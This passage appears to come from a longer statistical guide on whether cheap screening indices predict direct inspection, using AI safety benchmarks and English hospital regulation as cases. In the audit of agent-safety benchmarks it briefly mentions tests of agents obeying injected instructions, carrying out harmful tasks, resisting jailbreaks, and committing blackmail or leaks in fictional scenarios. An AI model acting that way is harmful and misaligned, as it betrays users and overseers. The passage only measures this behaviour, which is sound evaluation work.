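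The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compared a mathematics benchmark with one of multi-step reasoning on a public leaderboard. The correlation was −0.64 among 188 models and +0.50 among all 4,576. The first figure's margin of error is less than 0.1 either way, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. The formula above can't correct for this, because it assumes that one straight line fits all models.

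### Several models from one developer

Models from the same developer often share training data and safety methods, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated models. For an average, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to test prompts that researchers generate from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between responses, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide as much information as about 290 independent ones. Panels of automatic judges have the same problem. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models gave such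 similar answers that together they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

For a correlation between an index and an inspection, ρ is roughly the similarity of a developer's models on the index multiplied by their similarity under inspection, at least when the true correlation is small. Suppose both similarities are 0.7 and the sample has five models from each of four developers. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.49, or about 3, so the 20 models carry about as much information as seven independent ones. The confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 would widen from (0.37, 0.87) to roughly (−0.11, 0.95).

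A more general method is to draw developers at random with replacement, include all the models of each one drawn, and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this many times gives an interval that allows for the similarity between models from the same developer, although the interval is rough with fewer than about ten developers.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

Most of these problems appear in Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, who tested whether a developer choosing a model for an AI agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and decides whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries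 out harmful tasks. The researchers had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to draw conclusions. For the other three benchmarks they had 18 models in common, including these four:

| Model | R-Judge: share of harmless records cleared | InjecAgent: share of attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
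| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have scored well partly because it failed at the tasks. The model's InjecAgent score is also doubtful, because only 116 of its 300 answers were in a usable form. It resisted between 12% and 74% of the attacks, depending on how many of the unusable answers were safe.

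The benchmarks test different behaviour, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a developer who switches benchmarks may choose a different model.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and being safe on AgentHarm. Early in the project, they thought they had found a trade-off because, among seven models, those that cleared more harmless records tended to be less safe, with a rank correlation of −0.64. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce if the two tests were unrelated. The correlation for all 18 models is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

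### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Consider a model that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its sensitivity is 1. Its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, π. Substituting these values gives:

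F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π, the proportion of unsafe records, is 0.527, and a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The model best at recognizing safe records, o3-mini, scored only 0.702. If 90% of the records were unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.95.

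A model that flags every case can get a high F1 score because F1 gives no direct credit for clearing a harmless case. The same model's *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.5, no better than guessing. An assessor should compare every reported score with what a model could get by always giving the same answer, and ask for sensitivity and specificity separately.

The choice of score also affects correlations. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge but only 0.16 with specificity. The correlation with specificity had been 0.85 on the researchers' first nine models. Someone who stopped there would have concluded that R-Judge specificity mostly measured knowledge.

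### Partial correlation and general capability

Two tests can correlate because a third factor affects both. For AI models that factor is often general capability, which is the concern behind safetywashing. A *partial correlation* estimates what would remain if capability didn't vary. With *x* for the index, *y* for the inspection and *c* for capability, it is:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √[(1 − r_xc²) × (1 − r_yc²)]

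Suppose an index correlates at 0.6 with inspection results. If the index and the inspection results each correlate at 0.8 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.6 − 0.64) / 0.36, or −0.11, so the index provides almost no information beyond a capability score. If each correlates at 0.3 with capability, the partial correlation is 0.56.

Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. They ranked the models on every measure, used the capability ranks to predict the ranks on each of the other two measures, and correlated the prediction errors. They did this for three outcomes outside the four benchmarks: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to three published *jailbreaks*, or trick prompts.

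| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Capability predicted task success, and no safety score detectably added to that prediction. This is mildly reassuring, since a safety test shouldn't just measure competence. But the study had little statistical power. With 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of being detected. When the researchers resampled developers, the interval for the correlation between AgentHarm and task success ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so a strong negative relationship is still possible.

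The only clear result is the 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Capability hardly correlated with jailbreak resistance, so it can't explain the link. More likely, the two correlate because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. AgentHarm could therefore help an assessor choose which models to check for jailbreaks, but the result isn't evidence that it measures safety in general.

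Even this correlation is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 after resampling developers. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, so Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but the interval would have included zero if both models had been very safe.

When the researchers added newer models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40, though the change could be due to chance. Combining developers also hid large differences between them. The correlation was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models per developer, but they are a good reason to plot the developers separately.

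Adjusting for capability can also remove too little or too much. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not tool use, so adjusting for their scores leaves some of the agents' skill unaccounted for. But where safety requires knowledge, as in a medical chatbot, the adjustment removes part of the safety being measured. The unadjusted correlation is the right one for estimating how many unsafe systems a screen would catch. The partial correlation is useful for deciding whether a safety index is worth its cost when capability scores are already available.

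Besides capability, a shared scoring method could make two benchmarks correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that scoring by an AI judge predicted similar results better than measuring the same concept did. In Wang and colleagues' study, OpenAI models graded both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, but the correlation fell only to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini.

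### Citations and expert grades in British universities

British universities have long argued about whether citation counts could replace expert review of research. In the Research Excellence Framework of 2014, expert panels graded about 191,000 papers, books and other works from one to four stars, or left them unclassified. The grades affect how much public money each university gets. The exercise cost an estimated £246 million, which made citation counts tempting. Earlier studies had often found correlations of about 0.7 between citations and expert grades. Some researchers considered this high enough to replace the experts, while others considered it too low.

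In *The Metric Tide* (2015), the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) then compared the indicators with experts' grades for 149,670 individual works. None of the indicators had an overall correlation with the grades as high as 0.4. For works from 2008, which had had the most time to collect citations, HEFCE tried to identify the four-star ones by taking those with at least 41 citations. Only 51% of the works it picked had four stars, and it found only 50% of all the four-star works. Citation counts for works from that year had a correlation of 0.68 with grades in clinical medicine but −0.09 in philosophy. HEFCE concluded that metrics couldn't provide a like-for-like replacement for the experts.

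Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, objected that the exercise exists to assess institutions rather than single papers. For each university and field, they compared the share of works rated four stars with the share that were among the most-cited tenth for their field and year. The correlation between the two shares was above 0.8 in five fields, including physics, where it was 0.86.

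Citations and grades agree better when averaged over many papers because errors in individual papers partly cancel out. Suppose 10% of the variation in both citations and grades comes from real differences between universities, which affect both equally, and the rest is unrelated noise. For single papers the correlation is 0.10. For averages of 50 papers, the noise shrinks from 0.9 to 0.9/50 = 0.018, and the correlation rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.018), or 0.85. Both figures are correct, but an official who used the second to judge one scientist's paper would be making a serious mistake, as would an assessor who used a correlation between developers' average scores to clear a single AI system.

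Totals can be even more misleading. In mathematics, the *number* of highly cited works had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of four-star works, while the correlation between the *shares* was only 0.39. Large universities have more of both. Traag and Waltman simulated two unrelated measures, multiplied both by the same varying size, and got correlations of 0.7 to 0.8. Counts of user complaints and safety incidents would also correlate across chatbots, because popular chatbots have more of each. An assessor should divide both counts by the number of users before correlating them.

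Traag and Waltman prefer to report how much switching from expert review to citations would change the results. In biology the totals had a correlation of 0.98, yet the switch would typically change a university's number of four-star works by 32%, and its funding by a similar proportion. In physics the typical change was 12%. They estimated that a second panel of experts would also change the totals by 10–15% in many fields, so citations in physics agreed with the experts about as well as another panel might. That estimate comes from a simulation with assumed levels of disagreement, because no second panel had ever graded the same works.

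Some results can also change far more than the typical one. Aberystwyth University would have had 255% more four-star physics works under the citation measure, far beyond what Traag and Waltman expected from disagreement between experts. They didn't recommend replacing the experts, partly because universities might start pursuing citations instead of good research. They also pointed out that some panels consulted citation data and that other reviewers may have known the figures informally, so some of the agreement between expert ratings and citations may come from experts following the citations.

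## Setting a threshold for inspection, and a test of one in English hospitals

An assessor who uses an index to screen systems has to choose the score below which to send them for inspection. The best threshold depends on how common unsafe systems are, what an inspection costs, and how much damage an undetected unsafe system does.

### Screening the 400 systems

Suppose that 40 of the 400 systems are unsafe and that the index has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% at the chosen threshold. It flags 32 of the 40 unsafe systems and misses eight. It clears 288 of the 360 safe systems and flags the other 72.

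| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 72 | 104 |
| Cleared | 8 | 288 | 296 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of this table, but the assessor sees only the rows, because nobody knows in advance which systems are unsafe. Of the 104 flagged systems, 31% are unsafe, which is the index's precision, or *positive predictive value*. Of the 296 cleared systems, 97.3% are safe, which is the *negative predictive value*, and 2.7% are unsafe. The index classifies 80% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones correctly, yet more than two-thirds of the systems it flags are safe.

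If an inspection costs $20,000, inspecting all 400 systems costs $8 million. Inspecting only the flagged systems costs $2.08 million, or $65,000 for each unsafe system found. Inspecting the cleared group as well costs another $5.92 million and finds eight more unsafe systems, at $740,000 each. Inspecting only the flagged systems is therefore best if a missed unsafe system does between about $65,000 and $740,000 of damage on average. If the damage is lower, no inspection is worth its cost, and if it is higher, the assessor should inspect every system.

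Both figures follow from one rule, which says to inspect when:

probability that the system is unsafe × cost of missing an unsafe system > cost of an inspection

The rule assumes that inspectors recognise every unsafe system and that finding one prevents the damage. If they recognise only 80%, the upper figure rises from $740,000 to $925,000. The cost of a miss is hard to estimate, but an assessor who clears the 296 systems is in effect assuming it is below $740,000. That assumption may be reasonable for a chatbot that recommends films but is clearly wrong for one that could help someone make a weapon, so the two should have different thresholds.

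The $740,000 is also an average for the whole cleared group, and a system that barely passed is more likely to be unsafe than one with a nearly perfect score. The assessor should therefore calculate the effect of raising the threshold slightly. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 65%. The index then flags 162 systems, 36 of them unsafe. The 58 extra inspections cost $1.16 million and find four more unsafe systems, or $290,000 for each one found. If a miss costs $500,000, the assessor should raise the threshold, even though inspecting the whole cleared group would cost too much.

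The threshold is simpler to set with a calibrated formula that predicts each system's chance of being unsafe. If an inspection costs $20,000 and missing an unsafe system costs $500,000, the assessor should inspect every system with a predicted chance above 4% ($20,000 divided by $500,000). But the formula has to be accurate at such low probabilities, where the inspected sample contains very few unsafe systems to check it against.

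### When unsafe systems are rare or common

The same index gives very different results when the number of unsafe systems changes, even if its sensitivity and specificity remain at 80%:

| Unsafe systems among the 400 | Systems flagged | Unsafe share of flagged | Unsafe share of cleared | Cost of finding each unsafe system in the cleared group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82 | 4% | 0.25% | $7.9 million |
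| 40 | 104 | 31% | 2.7% | $740,000 |
| 320 | 272 | 94% | 50% | $40,000 |

With only four unsafe systems, about 79 of the 82 flagged ones are false alarms. Better specificity helps most here. Raising it from 80% to 95% would reduce the number of flagged systems from 82 to 23 without missing any more unsafe ones. Of the cleared systems, 99.75% are safe, only slightly more than the 99% of all systems that were safe before screening.

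When 320 systems are unsafe, the assessor can't reasonably use the index to clear any system, since half of the cleared systems are unsafe. The index could still help the assessor decide which systems to inspect first. English hospitals were in a similar position, as inspectors found fault with about four in five.

### Why some cleared systems need inspection

A real assessor doesn't know the numbers in the first table. If inspectors examine only the 104 flagged systems, they learn that 32 are unsafe and 72 are safe, but nothing about the other 296. The index's sensitivity is 100% if none of those 296 is unsafe and 24% (32/132) if 100 of them are, but the inspection results would be the same in either case.

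Calculating from the inspected systems alone makes the problem worse. Inspectors saw only systems that the index had flagged, so it appears to have flagged every unsafe system (a sensitivity of 100%) and every safe one (a specificity of zero). Medical statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*, and it arises whenever the result of a cheap test affects who gets the definitive one. Only the positive predictive value, 31%, is correct.

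The remedy is to inspect a random sample of the cleared systems. Suppose inspectors examine 60 of the 296 and find two unsafe. Scaling up gives an estimate of about ten unsafe systems in the cleared group (2/60 × 296), so the sensitivity is about 32/42, or 76%. Without the scaling, it would appear to be 32/34, or 94%. The estimate is still rough, because the cleared group could plausibly contain from 2 to 31 unsafe systems, which puts the sensitivity between 51% and 94%.

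An assessor who uses 20 of 100 inspections a year to check cleared systems at random will find, on average, about one unsafe system every two years. The same 20 inspections would find about six a year in the flagged group. The random checks are still worth keeping, even after a few years in which they have found nothing. Without them, the assessor can't tell whether the index has stopped working, and a developer whose system scores well can be certain that nobody will inspect it.

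### The rule of three

Even if the random checks find no unsafe systems at all, some could remain. The calculation is the same as for the testers whose 100 attacks all failed. At 95% confidence, the largest unsafe share *p* still compatible with *n* clean checks is the one that gives such a result a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

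| Random checks, all clean | Unsafe share that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Even if 60 checks find no failures, about one system in 20 could still be unsafe. A single failure among the 60 raises the upper limit on that share to nearly 8%.

The rule assumes that the group is much larger than the sample. This is true of a chatbot's conversations. An assessor can easily draw 3,000 of them, though having experts read them all may be expensive. The cleared group has only 296 systems, so each inspection covers a noticeable share of it and the assessor needs somewhat fewer. But if failures are so costly that the assessor wants to be 95% confident that no more than two of the 296 are unsafe, it would still take 187 clean inspections. At $20,000 each, these would cost $3.74 million, nearly two-thirds of the price of inspecting the whole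 group.

Combining several years of checks means fewer are needed each year, since 60 a year for five years makes 300. This works for systems that stay much the same, but AI developers replace their models so often that a clean result from three years ago may be for a product that no longer exists.

### An early screen for English hospitals

English hospital regulators have used screens like this for two decades, and researchers have compared the results with those of inspections. The regulators screen and inspect *trusts*, the National Health Service (NHS) organisations that each run one or more hospitals.

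The Healthcare Commission, the regulator until 2009, introduced a screen in 2005–06 to select trusts for inspection (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012, *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*). Each trust's board publicly declared whether the trust met a set of core standards, on subjects such as reporting safety incidents. Analysts then compared the declarations with other information, which by 2007–08 amounted to more than 1,700 data items from 35 organisations. They ranked the trusts by the number of standards on which a declaration looked doubtful, and inspectors visited the top 10%.

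The commission also inspected a random sample of the remaining trusts, at first 10% and later 7.5%. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group. When a random inspection found a problem the screen had missed, analysts used that case to choose better data for the next round.

The random sample allowed the commission to see that the screen doubled the inspectors' chance of finding a problem. From the 26% alone, it could not have told whether the screen was any better than choosing trusts at random. The same figures can be used to estimate how much the screen missed. If every trust had about the same number of standards to check, the high-risk tenth would account for only 18% of all the false declarations, and the other 82% would be in trusts that the screen had not flagged.

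The doubling may overstate how well the screen worked. *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025), a review for the present regulator, points out that the inspectors knew which trusts the screen had flagged. They may have looked harder for problems there.

### How Intelligent Monitoring scored a trust

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) took over in 2009. Between 2005 and 2009, hundreds of patients died needlessly at the Mid Staffordshire trust, and in 2013 a public inquiry called for better monitoring of risk. CQC responded with a new, much simpler index called Intelligent Monitoring, which it developed with the consultancy McKinsey.

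Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, set out its scoring rule. The index had about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff and patient surveys, reports from whistleblowers and the share of staff with a flu vaccination. On each one, a trust received 0 points for "no evidence of risk", 1 for "risk" or 2 for "elevated risk", mostly according to how far it was from the average or from a target. The risk score was the trust's total as a percentage of the worst possible total:

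risk score = 100 × sum of points / (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

For example, a trust with 150 applicable indicators, of which eight showed risk and three showed elevated risk, scored 14 of a possible 300 points, or 4.7%. CQC divided the scores into six bands. Band 1, the riskiest, started at 7%, band 3 at 4.5%, and band 6 covered everything below 2.5%. The example trust was in band 3, but would have been in band 4 if one fewer indicator had shown risk.

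Every indicator had the same weight, so a high death rate counted exactly as much as a low rate of flu vaccination.

### Risk scores against 103 inspections

CQC had also started a new kind of inspection in 2013. Large teams of clinicians, specialist inspectors and patient representatives visited each trust and rated it Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. CQC had committed to inspecting every trust by July 2016, whatever its risk score. Researchers therefore had inspection results for many trusts that the index would have cleared and that screening would normally have left uninspected.

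Griffiths and colleagues paired 103 of these inspections, completed by September 2015, with the trust's last risk score before the inspection. Like CQC, they treated bands 1 to 3 as high risk. They counted a trust as poor if inspectors rated it "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate".

| | Poor | Good or Outstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 43 | 10 | 53 |
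| Total | 82 | 21 | 103 |

The index classified 39 + 10 = 49 trusts correctly, or 47.6%. Someone with no information about the trusts who rated them all poor would have classified 82 correctly, or 79.6%.

That comparison is a little unfair, because calling every trust poor doesn't help anyone decide which to inspect first. Even a perfect ranking would have been right less often. If all 50 high-risk trusts had been poor, the index would have been right about those 50 and the 21 good ones, which is only 69%. A fairer test is whether poor trusts were more common in the high-risk group, and they weren't. Inspectors found that 78% of the high-risk trusts were poor, compared with 81% of the low-risk ones. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 48%, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each trust.

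The index did somewhat better at finding the 13 trusts that inspectors rated Inadequate. Of the thresholds that Griffiths and colleagues tried, the most successful treated only band 1 as high risk:

| | Inadequate | Any better rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (band 1) | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Low risk (bands 2–6) | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| Total | 13 | 90 | 103 |

This gives an accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 87.4% for never predicting Inadequate. Accuracy is again a poor guide, because a screen can score well on it without finding any Inadequate trusts. The predictive values are more informative. In band 1, 22% of trusts were Inadequate, compared with 9% of the others. A regulator that could carry out only 27 inspections would have found six Inadequate trusts by following the index, and three or four by choosing at random.

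So the index might have helped inspectors decide which trusts to visit first, but using it to decide which to skip would have been dangerous, since it missed seven of the 13 worst. Even the modest benefit is uncertain. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and more often if the threshold was chosen as the best of several. The index's sensitivity was 46% (6 of 13), with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 75%.

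Griffiths and colleagues conclude that CQC couldn't use the index to set priorities at all. Their data support that conclusion for poor trusts in general, but 13 cases are too few to tell whether it holds for those rated Inadequate. The sample may also be biased, because CQC could have used other information to bring forward visits to trusts it suspected were poor. If it was right about trusts with low risk scores, the index will look worse here than it was.

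### Fitting the weights to past inspections

One explanation for the failure was that giving all indicators equal weight let the useless ones obscure the useful ones. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* by fitting a separate weight for each indicator, with usable data on 57 indicators for 120 trusts.

When fitted on all 120 trusts, the formula gave the right rating for 72% of them. Rating every trust "Requires improvement" would have been right for 62%. But the formula was tested on the same ratings used to fit it, so Allen and colleagues also tested it as a regulator would have to use it. They fitted the weights on the half of the trusts that CQC had inspected first and predicted the ratings of the other half.

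| | Trusts used for fitting | Later trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall ratings | 100% | 24% |
| Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The perfect score is unimpressive because the formula had 57 adjustable weights and was fitted to only about 60 trusts. Some weights in the full model had the wrong sign, meaning a worse result on the indicator predicted a better rating. On the later trusts, the formula was one percentage point better than chance. Machine-learning methods did not produce a useful model either.

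Most of the Good and Outstanding ratings also came in the second half of the programme, so the formula was based on few good trusts when it was used to predict the later ratings. Allen and colleagues took this as a sign that CQC had managed to visit some of the worse trusts first. If so, CQC managers' judgement, which drew on more than the risk score, may have worked better than the index.

Better weights couldn't have recovered information lost in the scoring. Among the indicators of safety, 94% of results were "no evidence of risk", although inspectors found large differences between trusts. A trust just inside the limit on every indicator looked perfect, while a trust just outside the limit on one indicator and excellent on the rest looked riskier. Allen and colleagues recommend using the original figures, following them over time and collecting them for each hospital or department. David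 Demeritt and Henry Rothstein, two of Griffiths' co-authors, also blame averaging across a whole trust. In *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, an article by Britain's public research funder, UKRI, Rothstein gives the example of a hospital with superb stroke care and poor maternity care that gets a single score.

An assessor of AI systems could easily repeat both mistakes by converting test results to pass or fail before combining them and by giving one score to a developer with a safe chatbot and an unsafe coding agent.

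### Patient surveys and online reviews

Patients might notice things that administrative data miss. *How can patient experience scores be used to predict quality inspection ratings?* (Tallett, Poots and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,350 general practices (family doctors' surgeries), which CQC also inspects. A national survey in 2018 had collected 758,165 answers from patients on topics such as how well the doctor listened and how easy it was to get through by telephone. The researchers used a *decision tree*, which divides practices into groups through a series of questions, such as whether more than a certain share of patients called their overall experience very poor.

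The tree predicted 73% of the ratings correctly. Always predicting "Good" would have done almost as well, since 72% of the practices were rated Good, so the survey seems to add little when judged by accuracy alone.

The groups were more useful. In one group of 41 practices, inspectors had rated 32, or 78%, as Requires improvement or Inadequate, compared with 25% of all practices. At the other extreme, 7% of a group of 211 had such a rating. If CQC had inspected just the three riskiest groups, it would have visited 17% of the practices and found 35% of the poor ones. That is about twice as many as the same number of random visits would have found, but it would still have missed 65% of them.

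These figures are probably too optimistic, because Tallett and colleagues built and evaluated the tree on the same practices. They recommend testing it on later data and using it only to set priorities. Even a small improvement could be valuable, since CQC spent about £93 million on inspections in 2018–19.

Online reviews gave the most encouraging results for hospitals. Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, combined comments from Facebook, Twitter and two patient feedback sites into an average rating of one to five stars for the 90 days before each inspection, using a machine-learning model to convert the tweets to stars. They then asked what would have happened if CQC had been able to visit only 80 of the 262 hospitals and had chosen those with the lowest averages.

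| | Inadequate | Requires improvement | Good or Outstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 lowest averages | 14 | 56 | 10 | 80 |
| Other hospitals | 16 | 103 | 63 | 182 |

Of the 80 hospitals, 70 (87.5%) were poor, compared with about 58 (72%) if they had been chosen at random. The score is a plain average rather than a formula with dozens of weights fitted to earlier ratings, so it was much less prone to the overfitting that ruined the hospital formula. It was also up to date and available for individual hospitals.

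But CQC couldn't have used the reviews to identify hospitals that didn't need inspecting. Of the 182 hospitals with better averages, 65% were poor, including 16 of the 30 Inadequate ones. Griffiths and Leaver suggest that patients don't see some of the problems inspectors found there, and they advise against relying on reviews alone. User ratings of chatbots probably have the same limitation, because users notice rudeness at once but may never learn that a confident answer was wrong.

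### Whether the inspectors were right

All these studies treat the inspectors' ratings as the truth, so the index may have taken the blame for unreliable inspections.

Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 members of CQC inspection teams to rate ten short extracts from earlier reports. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.79 for individual inspectors and 0.85 for simulated groups of five. It varied a lot between extracts. For one, 93% of inspectors chose Good, while for another, 51% chose Requires improvement and 48% chose Good. Some inspectors had their own definitions of the ratings. One was that an Outstanding service is one you would travel 100 miles to use.

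This level of disagreement is too small to explain the failure of Intelligent Monitoring. If we take 0.85 as the reliability of a rating, its correlation with an index could still be as high as √0.85, or 0.92. Even at the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval, 0.57, the maximum would be 0.75, and the index showed almost no relationship with the ratings. Real inspections may be less reliable, however, because the inspectors in the study all read the same text, whereas two teams visiting the same hospital could talk to different people and see different wards.

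Inspectors can also agree with each other and still miss what matters. *A Comparison of Regulatory Maternity Unit Ratings With Clinical Outcomes* (Henderson, Gurol‐Urganci and colleagues, 2025) compared CQC's ratings of 156 maternity units with outcomes for 501,719 women who gave birth there in 2018–19 and their babies.

| CQC rating of the unit | Severe complications, mothers | Severe complications, babies | Stillbirths and deaths within 28 days |
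|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 1.2% | 4.3% | 0.14% |
| Good | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.14% |
| Requires improvement or Inadequate | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.16% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the women's age, health and circumstances and for the type of unit. Both kinds of severe complication were, if anything, least common in the worst-rated units.

The ratings could still be meaningful. They also cover kindness, responsiveness and leadership, which may matter to patients without changing the complication rate. The data exclude premature births and twins, where good care might make more difference, and about a third of the units had gone more than a year without an inspection. But a woman who chose an Outstanding unit expecting fewer complications would have been mistaken.

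So an index that fails to predict inspectors' ratings might still predict harm to patients, and Intelligent Monitoring did include death rates. Conversely, online reviews may predict ratings partly because inspectors and patients both notice polite staff and clean wards, a possibility Griffiths and Leaver raise. Before judging an index by its agreement with inspections, an assessor should check the inspections against the outcomes they are supposed to prevent, where such outcomes exist.

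### What the regulator uses now

After the criticism, CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring with a new model, CQC Insight. According to UKRI, CQC told a parliamentary committee that it had looked for the indicators and combinations of indicators most strongly related to ratings, and had used the results to build the new model. Fenney and colleagues searched for a published evaluation of how well CQC Insight predicts risk and found none.

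Meanwhile CQC has had fewer inspections to learn from. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) reports 15,757 inspections in 2019 and 6,734 in 2023. By 2024 the average rating was almost four years old. Ratings of Outstanding, the highest grade, were the oldest, at nearly five years on average.

The current screen covers care homes, family doctors and other services as well as hospitals. The Care Quality Commission's *Risk Categorisation*, an official description from March 2026, says that it produces about 46,000 scores a month. Separate risk models cover adult social care, general practice, independent health care, and urgent and emergency care. Simple rules then combine a model's result with the service's last rating:

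| Category | Main ways for a service to enter it |
|---|---|
| Very High | A Very High score from a risk model; an Inadequate rating; a Requires improvement rating more than five years old; or two years of registration without any rating |
| High | A High score from a risk model; or, if no model covers the service, a Requires improvement rating one to five years old, or a Good or Outstanding rating more than six years old |
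| Medium | Most other services |

Inspectors use the category to decide where to go first, and they can overrule it if they have local information. This is more modest than using it to clear services, and there is no "Low" category to suggest that a service is safe. Treating unrated services and old poor ratings as risks is also sensible, since a lack of recent evidence is a reason to inspect.

However, the six-year limit on Good and Outstanding ratings applies only to services without a risk model. If a model keeps giving a service a medium or low score, the service can stay in the Medium category no matter how old its Good rating is, so an error in the model could go unnoticed for years.

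CQC says it compares the categories with inspection results, but verification bias limits what it can learn from this. If inspectors mostly visit High and Very High services, they will collect little evidence about Medium ones, and that evidence will come disproportionately from services someone already had reason to suspect. Fenney and colleagues repeat a recommendation from a 2005 government review that risk-based regulation should always include a small amount of random inspection. A random sample of Medium services, like the 7.5% of unflagged trusts that the Healthcare Commission inspected in 2007–08, would let CQC estimate how many poor services its screen misses.

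## What comparisons of cheap tests with direct assessment of AI have found

Comparisons of cheap AI tests with direct assessment are much smaller than the hospital studies. Most cover six models or fewer, and most concern capability rather than safety. They can still show whether a cheap test ranks models correctly and whether its scores match real success rates, so that a model scoring 60% succeeds in about 60% of real cases.

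### Benchmark scores and staff work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI assesses the same models both with its capabilities index, which is cheap for anyone who uses the published scores, and directly, with hand-graded tests on staff work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round of these tests had 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models tested got about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

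Graders used a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, averaged over the tasks. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the work. In November, Hong applied the same standard to newer models.

| Round | Epoch's index | Staff work |
|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra 169, Claude Fable 5.1 166 | 65% each |
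| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly equal | GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, Claude Fable 5.2 82% |

The models compared in October differed slightly on the index but not in staff work, while those compared in November tied on the index but differed by 17 points in staff work. The other well-known index, from Artificial Analysis, wouldn't have predicted such a gap either. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi put GPT-6.2 Astra only three points behind Fable on that index.

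Some of the 17-point gap could be due to chance. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The tasks also come from a single research group, so another employer might see a different gap.

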